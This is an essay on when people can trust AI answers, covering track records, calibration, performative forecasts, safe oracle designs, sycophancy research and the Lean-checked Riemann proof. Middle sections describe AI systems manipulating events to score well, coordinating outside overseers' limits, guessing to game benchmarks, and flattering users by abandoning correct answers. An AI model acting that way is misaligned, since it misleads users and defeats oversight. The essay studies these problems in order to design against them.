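Goldman argues that people can check an expert's record without already knowing the truth, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, laypeople can conclude that she has some special way of knowing, even if they don't know what it is. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. With moles, the answers eventually come from biopsies and years of follow-up.

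Testers can also give two AI systems exactly the same cases. Suppose both apps have judged 1,000 moles whose true nature doctors later established, and one was right about 965 and the other about 935. Suppose also that they disagreed about only 60 moles, and the first app was right about 45 of those, or three in four. That figure is a better guide for the man than the similar overall scores, because the apps disagree about his mole. The figure for cases in which the first app gives the all-clear and the second doesn't would be better still.

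A well-known argument that users should set their own reasons aside entirely also depends on the AI having a better record, but someone has to establish that record first.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have developed this reliance on records into a theory of justified trust in computers. It starts from Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They hold that people can be justified in believing an opaque simulation, because the justification can come from outside the computation, and they name four sources for it:

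- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build differently structured models of the same thing and see which results they share. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, but one had a larger share of the population falling ill, by 5 to 10 per cent. That supports the timing more than the size.
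- A history of successes and failures with the techniques used.
- Expert knowledge, which is often weak support by itself.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. A system that learned to assess moles from examples can't be verified against equations of skin disease, because it has none, so the case for trusting it has to rest mostly on validation.

One difficulty is that the theory can count a person as justified even if he has no evidence that the process is reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a user as justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. By this definition, the man is justified even if he picked the better app by luck. The definition can't help him choose an app, though it may be an acceptable account of justification.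 Durán and Formanek partly meet the difficulty by requiring researchers who appeal to a test to give reasons for thinking the test itself is reliable. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

The phrase "for that task" is ambiguous. The man's task might be reading moles, reading moles on forearms, or reading moles on forearms in dim photographs from an old phone. The app's reliability may differ for each, and the definition doesn't specify which one counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In practice, he should prefer the narrowest description that has enough tested cases, as long as it includes everything known to affect accuracy.

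Durán also argues that accuracy in tests is not enough to make a system reliable. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, which Durán treats as roughly 95 per cent accuracy. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán concludes that facial traits still gave them no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal.

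The conclusion is right, but the example shows that the test was a poor guide to reliability, not that a reliable system can leave its users unjustified. About four in ten of the photographs were of people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. Suppose instead that one passer-by in a hundred is a criminal, and that the network correctly classifies 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else. About five out of six of the people it flags will be innocent. Even this assumes that the network would be as accurate on new photographs, and Durán doubts that it would be on a larger and more diverse set. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. A track record is evidence of that tendency, but the strength of the evidence depends on which cases the record includes.

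### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a tester draws 300 cases at random from all those that people send to an app, has doctors establish the right answers, and finds that the app made no errors. If the app's true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is about 4.9 per cent for an error rate of 1 per cent, and lower for higher error rates. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

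If an AI gives n answers without an error, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate, p, is about 3/n. This follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 correct answers in a row, and a single error among 300 answers would raise it from 1 per cent to about 1.6. The one correct answer that Croesus got from Delphi was strong evidence that the oracle hadn't guessed, but very weak evidence about how often it was right, because by the exact formula one success ruled out only error rates above 95 per cent.

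Strictly, "95 per cent confidence" means that an app with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the error rate is below 1 per cent also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester began by treating every error rate as equally likely, that probability is almost exactly 95 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. If 3 of the 300 moles were melanomas, the app caught all three, but the other 297 cases don't measure how often it misses one. With three cases, the same calculation puts the limit on missed melanomas at 63 per cent. An app that missed half of all melanomas would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Missing a melanoma could kill the man, yet a test with an excellent overall score has barely measured how often the app does it. If none of the 300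 photographs showed skin like his, the test sets no limit on the error rate for people like him.

### When the new case is different

The usual objection to trusting a record is that past success may not carry over to the new case. Durán and Formanek themselves warn against taking a method that worked in one domain into a completely different one. With an opaque system it can be hard to tell when a case is too different, because nobody knows which features affect the system's answer. Narla and colleagues reported an example in 2018, from their work on a system for classifying skin lesions. The system seemed more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Such a system could do very well on hospital photographs and worse on photographs that people take at home.

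Testing can't fully replace transparency. We know roughly why a mercury thermometer works, so we can predict without trying it that it will fail below mercury's freezing point. An account of how the skin classifier worked might have exposed the problem with rulers before anyone collected photographs without them. Without such an account, testers have to guess which changes might matter and try them one by one. A layperson may not be able to judge whether they tried the right ones, since knowing what makes two moles relevantly alike is part of a dermatologist's expertise.

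Almost every track record has a further bias. Testers can score only the questions whose answers somebody can establish, while people most need to defer on questions that nobody around them can answer. If those questions are harder, the record will overstate the system's accuracy on them. Testers can partly correct for this, as Goldman's eclipse example suggests, by using questions that were hard when the system answered them but have since been settled. Questions about experiments that finished after the system's training work well, because the results can't have been in the training data. Sorting the checked questions by difficulty also helps. If accuracy falls from 99 per cent on easy questions to 80 per cent on hard ones, nobody should assume it will be 99 per cent on even harder ones.

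People also have to keep checking an AI's answers. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want trust in AI to rest on competence that a system can demonstrate and on its answers being open to refutation. They worry that people may stop reviewing answers critically as AI systems take over more of the production of knowledge. If that happens, a track record that was accurate when people compiled it will gradually stop reflecting the questions people ask.

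### Stated confidence

Even a representative record gives only an average accuracy across many answers. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time could be nearly certain to be right about most moles and close to guessing about a few, and the man wants to know which kind his is. He can learn this from the confidence the system states for its answer, if that confidence is well calibrated.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities the model assigned to answers on a multiple-choice exam with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points after the initial training on text, which is very good, but 7.4 points after the further training that made the model into a usable assistant. Confidence is a much worse guide on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) asked models how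 confident they were in their answers to questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Most models got fewer than one in ten right while giving high confidence, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. So calibration, like a track record, can fail when new questions are unlike the old ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why a model would confidently state falsehoods. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's analysis implies that a model that has had only its initial training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

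Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the deduction is nine points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 0.9.

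An OpenAI comparison of two of its models shows how much the scoring rule matters. On a test of short factual questions, the older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly, but it declined to answer about half of the questions and got only 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model first, but the newer one is better for anyone who has to act on the answers, because it was right nearly half the time when it did answer, compared with about a quarter for the older model.

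Developers have since replaced these models, so a user needs figures for the system he has. If he asks it many questions of one kind, he can get them by recording its stated confidence in each answer and checking the answers later. If that confidence is accurate, about 90 of 100 independent answers given at 90 per cent will be right, and chance alone will rarely move the total by more than six either way. If only 75 are right, he should treat the system's next "90 per cent" on that kind of question as about 75 per cent.

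## Testing whether the machine's answers aim at the truth

An app's verdict on a mole affects whether the mole gets tested, though not whether it is cancerous. People whose moles the app flags get biopsies, and most people who get the all-clear don't. Suppose the developer keeps training the app by deducting a point for every error discovered. Biopsies reveal wrong warnings within weeks, but a wrong all-clear may take years to surface. The training will then push the app towards answering "harmless" in doubtful cases, even if it could have told that some of those moles were dangerous.

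A capable AI can be a bad source to defer to if its rewards depend on what people do after reading its answers, because the best-rewarded answer may not be the true one. Greater ability doesn't remove this problem, since a system that is good at predicting facts about its subject may also be good at predicting how readers will respond.

### A prophecy that fulfils itself

The standard way to reward honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. One common rule penalises her by the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, a forecast of 0.7 has the lowest expected penalty. Most work on these rules assumes that the forecast can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper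 Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without that condition. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

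p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

With the squared penalty, four possible announcements compare as follows.

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after readers react | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are all honest in that each is accurate once people have read it, which makes each what mathematicians call a fixed point. But an accurate forecast of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which shrinks as the event becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. The AI therefore scores better with a forecast of 90 per cent, which frightens depositors, or 10 per cent, which calms them, than with one of 60 per cent. The 10 and 90 per cent forecasts score equally well, although depositors wouldn't consider them equally good. The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain,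 which makes a run almost certain but still exaggerates its probability.

Checking the track record would not reveal this. Someone who checked the newspaper's forecasts of certain runs would find that about 95 per cent came true, and might reasonably conclude that the AI knew a lot about banks.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem isn't limited to this example. Every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report gets the best score when forecasts have no influence) fails in some cases, even where only one forecast would be honest. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that makes the dishonesty as small as she likes. But the stakes then differ enormously from one probability to another, so a system trained on the rule might be accurate near two-thirds and inaccurate near a half. With three or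 more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a more encouraging result for yes-or-no predictions, constructing a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of them.

Whether a real system would behave like this depends on how its developers train it. A model that learns from old newspapers can't improve its score by causing a bank run, because the events it is scored on have already been settled. It has an incentive to influence events only when its score depends on events that its own answers helped to bring about. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods avoid this incentive by treating the readers' latest reaction as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to an honest forecast. If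 there are several honest forecasts, the one it reaches depends on where the training started, not on which would score best.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another remedy is to cut the link between the reward and the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version the counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

1. Someone asks for a quantity that an automatic process can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
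2. The oracle answers, and a random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people will. In that case the oracle gets a reward of zero, whatever it answered, and its run ends before they read it.
4. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, the draw hides the answer for good. The automatic process waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

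The oracle can be rewarded only when its answer is hidden, and a hidden answer can't influence anyone. Its best policy is therefore to report what it expects to happen if nobody sees the answer. People who do see the answer get the same prediction, because the oracle had to give it before the draw that decided whether to hide it.

To show the effect, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the profits ran from 25 down to 0. When people saw it, a company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have made 6, it learned to predict 6, and publication then raised the profit to 7.8. (A prediction of 10.5 would have come true exactly.)

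The design suits questions with a definite answer that someone will establish even when the oracle's reply stays hidden. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody must try the treatment even when the reply is hidden. For the mole app, everyone whose verdict was hidden in the draw would need a biopsy. This would also remove the bias towards "harmless", because wrong all-clears would count as much as wrong warnings. However, learning is slow, because if one answer in a hundred is hidden, the developer has to collect 100 answers to score one.

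The scheme fails if anyone can tamper with the automatic scoring. It also fails if, when an answer is hidden, people ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, so a forecast could again influence the event.

A deeper objection is that the answer describes a situation the reader isn't in. The forecast assumes that nobody will read it, and Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that this assumption is false once someone has. This is a serious defect for a depositor who wants to know whether to withdraw her savings today. It matters less to a regulator deciding whether to step in, because she may want to know how likely a run is without a public warning. It doesn't matter to the man with the mole, because reading the answer won't change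 the cells in his arm.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what it can be. People first list the replies they consider safe to receive, which might be just "yes" and "no". The oracle picks one, people act on it, and the oracle gets a reward that depends on how things turn out. The reward must be for that one answer only, because otherwise the oracle could gain from a series of replies that are each harmless but together steer the reader.

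Suppose the oracle must choose from a short list of ten companies the one whose shares will do best next week. It gets 1 point if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and evenly spaced fractions in between. Because it can only choose from the list, it can't write a persuasive essay, but naming a company can still move its share price. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, it can get the full point by naming almost any of the ten.

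The design therefore works best when the correct reply doesn't depend on whether people hear it. It also works when hearing the reply changes events without changing which reply is best, a property that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving". For example, if one company would have come first anyway and the oracle's naming it only widens its lead, investors still learn something true about the market. The design works worst on questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

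Low-bandwidth oracles can answer some questions even when no automatic process could score the answers. A foundation might ask which of fifty research projects to fund, then fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle by how much better its choice did. The foundation's staff could even compare the two projects by their own impressions. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard this flexibility as an advantage, but it brings back part of the original problem, because the oracle would then earn the most reward by picking projects that impress the staff.

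The short list is also hard to extend. A five-bit message lets an oracle choose among 32 replies. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, two oracles could each supply half of the message, but this is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the oracles might coordinate on a combined message that nobody would have put on the list.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

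The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to keep such incentives out of training altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, such as those about an election, it could answer as if it had no effect on the rest of the world, much as a counterfactual oracle does.

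*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea formally and lets the system predict the effects of its own answers. Developers train the system's central predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that someone would reach by starting from given initial probabilities and updating them correctly on all the data. They must also prepare the data so that a source's claim isn't recorded as fact. If a website claims that harmless growths never itch, the data record only that the website made the claim. The predictor must then use everything else it has learned to assign a probability to the separate statement that such growths itch. This lets users ask what is true as well as what people tend to say.

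The training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers fix the data in advance and never reward the predictor for anything that happens after people see its answers. They may not even choose between two versions by comparing how well each did in use. Later events can enter the training data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

Such a predictor could estimate the chance of a bank run given each possible announcement, and it would have nothing to gain from any of them. In this design, a separate layer of ordinary code then chooses which figure to publish. It follows written rules that outsiders can audit, for instance by preferring the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The same layer withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of serious harm by more than a set threshold.

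The paper's main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even with the release layer in place. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors that do equally well on the training objective, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

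Those figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but they don't measure them. To bring about a complicated harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many related questions in a coordinated way. Random errors seldom line up like that, and consequence-invariant training doesn't push the predictor towards such coordination. Bengio and colleagues argue that even a hidden goal that emerged inside the predictor would need the same pattern of errors, which the training penalises as inaccuracy. They concede that a predictor might hold beliefs it never expresses in words, and that their method of making it spell out its reasoning only partly deals with this.

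The guarantee rests on several further assumptions:

- The data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, and nobody has slanted the data or the initial probabilities.
- Developers can reliably separate claims from facts. The paper states what a method for this must achieve but doesn't supply one.
- The predictor can carry the distinction into subjects where it has seen few direct observations. The paper treats this as something that experiments must confirm.

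The theorem also covers only a single predictor that might have aims of its own. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the predictor's advice.

The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, and that limit matters most for deference. "Honest" here means that the answers follow from the data and the initial probabilities, not from what the answers would bring about. A Scientist AI whose data on moles came almost entirely from pale skin could be honest and still wrong about the man's arm, so it would need a track record like any other source. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The system doesn't yet exist in full, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep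 AI in check?* still described it as something researchers were building.

### Answering with a range

Choosing among several self-consistent forecasts remains awkward, even for code that follows written rules. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. If it announces 10 per cent, investors stay away and the forecast becomes accurate. If it announces 90 per cent, investors fund her and that forecast becomes accurate too. A forecast of 80 per cent is also self-consistent, though precariously so. Her question doesn't determine which figure the oracle should give, so it has to choose on other grounds, and its choice affects her company. Heitzig doesn't object to this influence, since people consult oracles in order to act on the answers, but worries that a capable system could use its freedom to choose among self-consistent forecasts.

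Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. To be self-consistent, the set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it and acted on that part. There can be several such sets, but a theorem about ordered collections guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set, so it doesn't have to choose among them.

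The bank example shows roughly how this works. Suppose the chance of a run is 30 per cent if the newspaper prints no forecast. Announcing 30 per cent would reassure some readers and lower the chance to about 25. Announcing 25 would lower it to about 20, and repeating this would eventually bring it to 10 per cent, where announcing the figure no longer changes it. If the oracle must report an unbroken range, its answer is "10 to 30 per cent". This assumes that a range never moves readers further than the individual figures within it would.

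The answer leaves out 60 and 90 per cent, although each would come true if the newspaper announced it. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from 30 per cent and keeps correcting the forecast will never reach either figure. A variant includes every self-consistent figure, but here it would have to stretch from 10 to at least 90 per cent, which is too wide to help a depositor much. The oracle also needs information about how people would react to forecasts it never publishes, and events reveal only their reaction to the one it does publish. Heitzig lists this problem among the open questions.

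### What chatbots do when users object

Present chatbots are trained in nearly the opposite way. According to LawZero, they first learn to imitate human text and are then rewarded for answers that users approve of. Users often approve of true answers, but they also approve of agreement, so we would expect sycophancy. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from those rewards. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one study it covers, small models that had not yet had any such training abandoned about half of their answers when challenged without a supporting argument. In another, sycophancy grew mainly when developers trained models on human preferences.

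Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, ran one of the larger experiments on disagreement. They put 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history to 14 models, then challenged each answer, regardless of whether it was right, with set phrases that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Other challenges attacked the model's evidence, its competence or its right to give advice. Another language model classified the 32,340 replies after the researchers had compared its labels with human ones.

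The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and substituted a different claim in under 2 per cent. But they validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, by apologising, praising or agreeing, and openly resisted in only 2 per cent. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59 per cent of those the model still kept its original claim, so a user who reads "I apologise" as a correction will often be mistaken.

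The same politeness can hide a real correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when a question contains a false assumption, models object in agreeable, indirect language. In its study with 300 people, a reply's structure and phrasing were related to how well it corrected their beliefs.

When a user challenged health advice, the models in Alnasser and colleagues' experiment referred the matter to an outside authority, typically a doctor, in 57 per cent of replies. That may be sensible advice for the man with the mole, but it gives him no information about the mole itself.

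GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent, but the more capable models didn't all behave alike. (Developers have since replaced many of the models in the study.) Ability is also a poor guide to how models handle misleading arguments. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong solutions to probability exercises, some written by other models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best without the wrong solutions, but both became highly vulnerable when a wrong solution came with a model's justification.

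Arguments can also sway a model by attacking the idea of having a firm position at all. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, wrote 90 such challenges. In one example, they cited a theory that nobody has a stable self and asked whether the model's commitment to avoiding harm could then bind it. Models gave way at least partly in 23 to 87 per cent of cases, and completely in no more than about 12 per cent. Human judges often disagreed about what counted as partly giving way, so the figures that include those cases deserve some caution.

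### When a challenge improves the answer

A model that never changed its answers would be no better, because some of its first answers are wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how often four small open models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones when told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, first answered 66 per cent of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. When allowed a long reply to the challenge, it abandoned 14 per cent of its right answers but corrected 43 per cent of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut the replies off after 96 tokens (a few dozen words), the model corrected only 12 per cent of its wrong answers and its accuracy didn't improve.

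If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the challenge changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak.

The challenge therefore helps only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold was 76 per cent. The condition is harder to meet for more accurate models. In Alnasser and colleagues' experiment, about 96 per cent of first answers to factual questions were right. At that accuracy, an empty challenge helps only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than 24 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

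*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for conversational questions with short factual answers, where challenges without any argument turned right answers wrong but didn't correct wrong ones. The kind of question may explain the difference. A model can redo a calculation or compare four given options again, but if it never learned somebody's birthday, thinking longer won't supply it. A model can also yield when it does know the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that three small models kept answering correctly when the researchers swapped the options. Challenges without any argument still overturned 39 per cent of those answers from one model, 11 per cent from another and under 1 per cent from the third.

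### How pressure weakens the evidence

The earlier app judges nine in ten moles of either kind correctly, so an all-clear raises the man's confidence that his mole is harmless from 50 to 90 per cent. Now suppose he tells the app he is sure it's nothing, and that such remarks make the app change 40 per cent of its "suspicious" verdicts to "harmless". It will then give the all-clear to 94 per cent of harmless moles, but also to 46 per cent of dangerous ones, so an all-clear should leave him only 67 per cent confident that his mole is harmless.

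If the app still answers "suspicious" after his remark, that answer is as strong a sign of danger as it was before. The app would give it for 54 per cent of dangerous moles and 6 per cent of harmless ones, which is still a ratio of nine to one. An unwelcome answer from a sycophantic source can therefore be good evidence even when a welcome one isn't, provided that pressure doesn't make the source withdraw correct warnings more often than mistaken ones.

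A user can also learn from a change of answer under an empty challenge. Lee's figures for Qwen3-4B with long replies imply that about three-quarters or more of the answers it kept were right. When it switched, the new answer was right at most 62 per cent of the time. The new answer was still more likely to be right than the old one, which was right in at most 38 per cent of those cases, so the user should accept the new answer but trust it less than an answer the model kept.

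The man can check for this by asking about the mole in two fresh conversations, saying in one that he thinks it's harmless and in the other that he fears it's a melanoma. If each answer matches what he said, he has learned nothing about the mole. If both answers are the same, his remarks probably didn't decide them, though the app may still be wrong for other reasons.

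## Checking a machine-made work that nobody understands

People can test a proof, a program or a recipe for a drug without knowing anything about the AI system that made it, whereas a one-word diagnosis of a mole contains nothing to examine. If the test is good enough, a sound proof from an unreliable source is worth as much as one from a reliable source.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who had given up such tests. One of them, Simon, is a genius. At first he proves his results in the usual way. Later he starts telling his colleagues that a proof is too long to write out but that he has verified it himself. They can't always find a proof of their own, but Simon's prestige is so great that they accept his results anyway, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way to justify a theorem.

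Tymoczko's real case was the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand special cases and having a computer work through them. This took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand. Tymoczko saw no difference in form between "by computer" and "Simon says". But the Martians had only Simon's prestige to go on, whereas people had good grounds from engineering and physics for thinking computers reliable. He therefore accepted the theorem and concluded that people know it partly by experiment, unlike the theorems of traditional mathematics.

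Tyler Burge resisted that conclusion in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that a person may accept what a source presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. He extended this to computers, whose power to reason correctly derives from the people who designed them. On his view, a mathematician can rely on a computer's proof without first collecting evidence that the computer works. She needs her eyes to read the result, but what she sees on the screen isn't part of her justification, so her knowledge of the theorem need not be experimental.

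Burge has a point that a long human proof isn't experimental just because the mathematician relies on memory, notes and other people's theorems. If it were, almost all of modern mathematics would be experimental. But in his account, we are entitled to rely on such sources only until we have a reason for doubt, and there are plenty of reasons to doubt machine proofs. Chatbots write fluent nonsense, and proof-checking software has had bugs. Mathematicians who receive a proof from an AI therefore do roughly what Tymoczko described and gather evidence that the machinery works.

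### How a proof checker works

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and declared themselves "99 per cent sure", and that Hales decided only a machine could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced a project to have a machine check every step, and he finished it in August 2014.

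A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formally written proof follows. It can't check an ordinary mathematical paper, so a person or an AI has to write the proof in a language that makes every definition and inference explicit. The best-known such language is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

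Lean has a large layer that translates the shorthand people write into a very long series of elementary steps, and a small one, the kernel, that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel should reject any invalid step the large layer produces, so confidence in the reasoning depends mainly on the kernel. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing the business.

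### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals zero. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Some are easy to find and follow a simple pattern. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. Thousands of published results had assumed it.

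Alpöge published no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of Lean code with 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no explanatory comments. Studying the code at one line a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take more than 140 years.

The note only outlines an argument. Mathematicians had already used Stepanov's method to prove a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it, which was to use a chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain gets longer as the argument includes more primes. Alpöge steered the early work, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and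 that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean. The day after it, volunteers answered all four in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

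1. Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge's final theorem uses the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. He didn't write it, it fits on one line, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can turn it into elementary steps without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw steps.
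3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? Several checkers accepted the raw steps, including Lean's own kernel and others that outsiders had written in different programming languages. They ran on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

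The third question matters because a formal proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, users say that people who claim a famous result are commonly told that they have changed the statement of the theorem or are assuming extra axioms. An axiom is a claim that a proof may use without proving it. An author who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder "sorry". Maier reports that a search of the 17 million lines found no placeholders and no new axioms, and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

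The checks took far less time than the proof. One checker finished in 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, according to Xataka. On the morning of 22 November, a few of the slowest checks were still running, but none had rejected the proof. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland, who documented the checks at MIT, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

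### From Claude to the checkers

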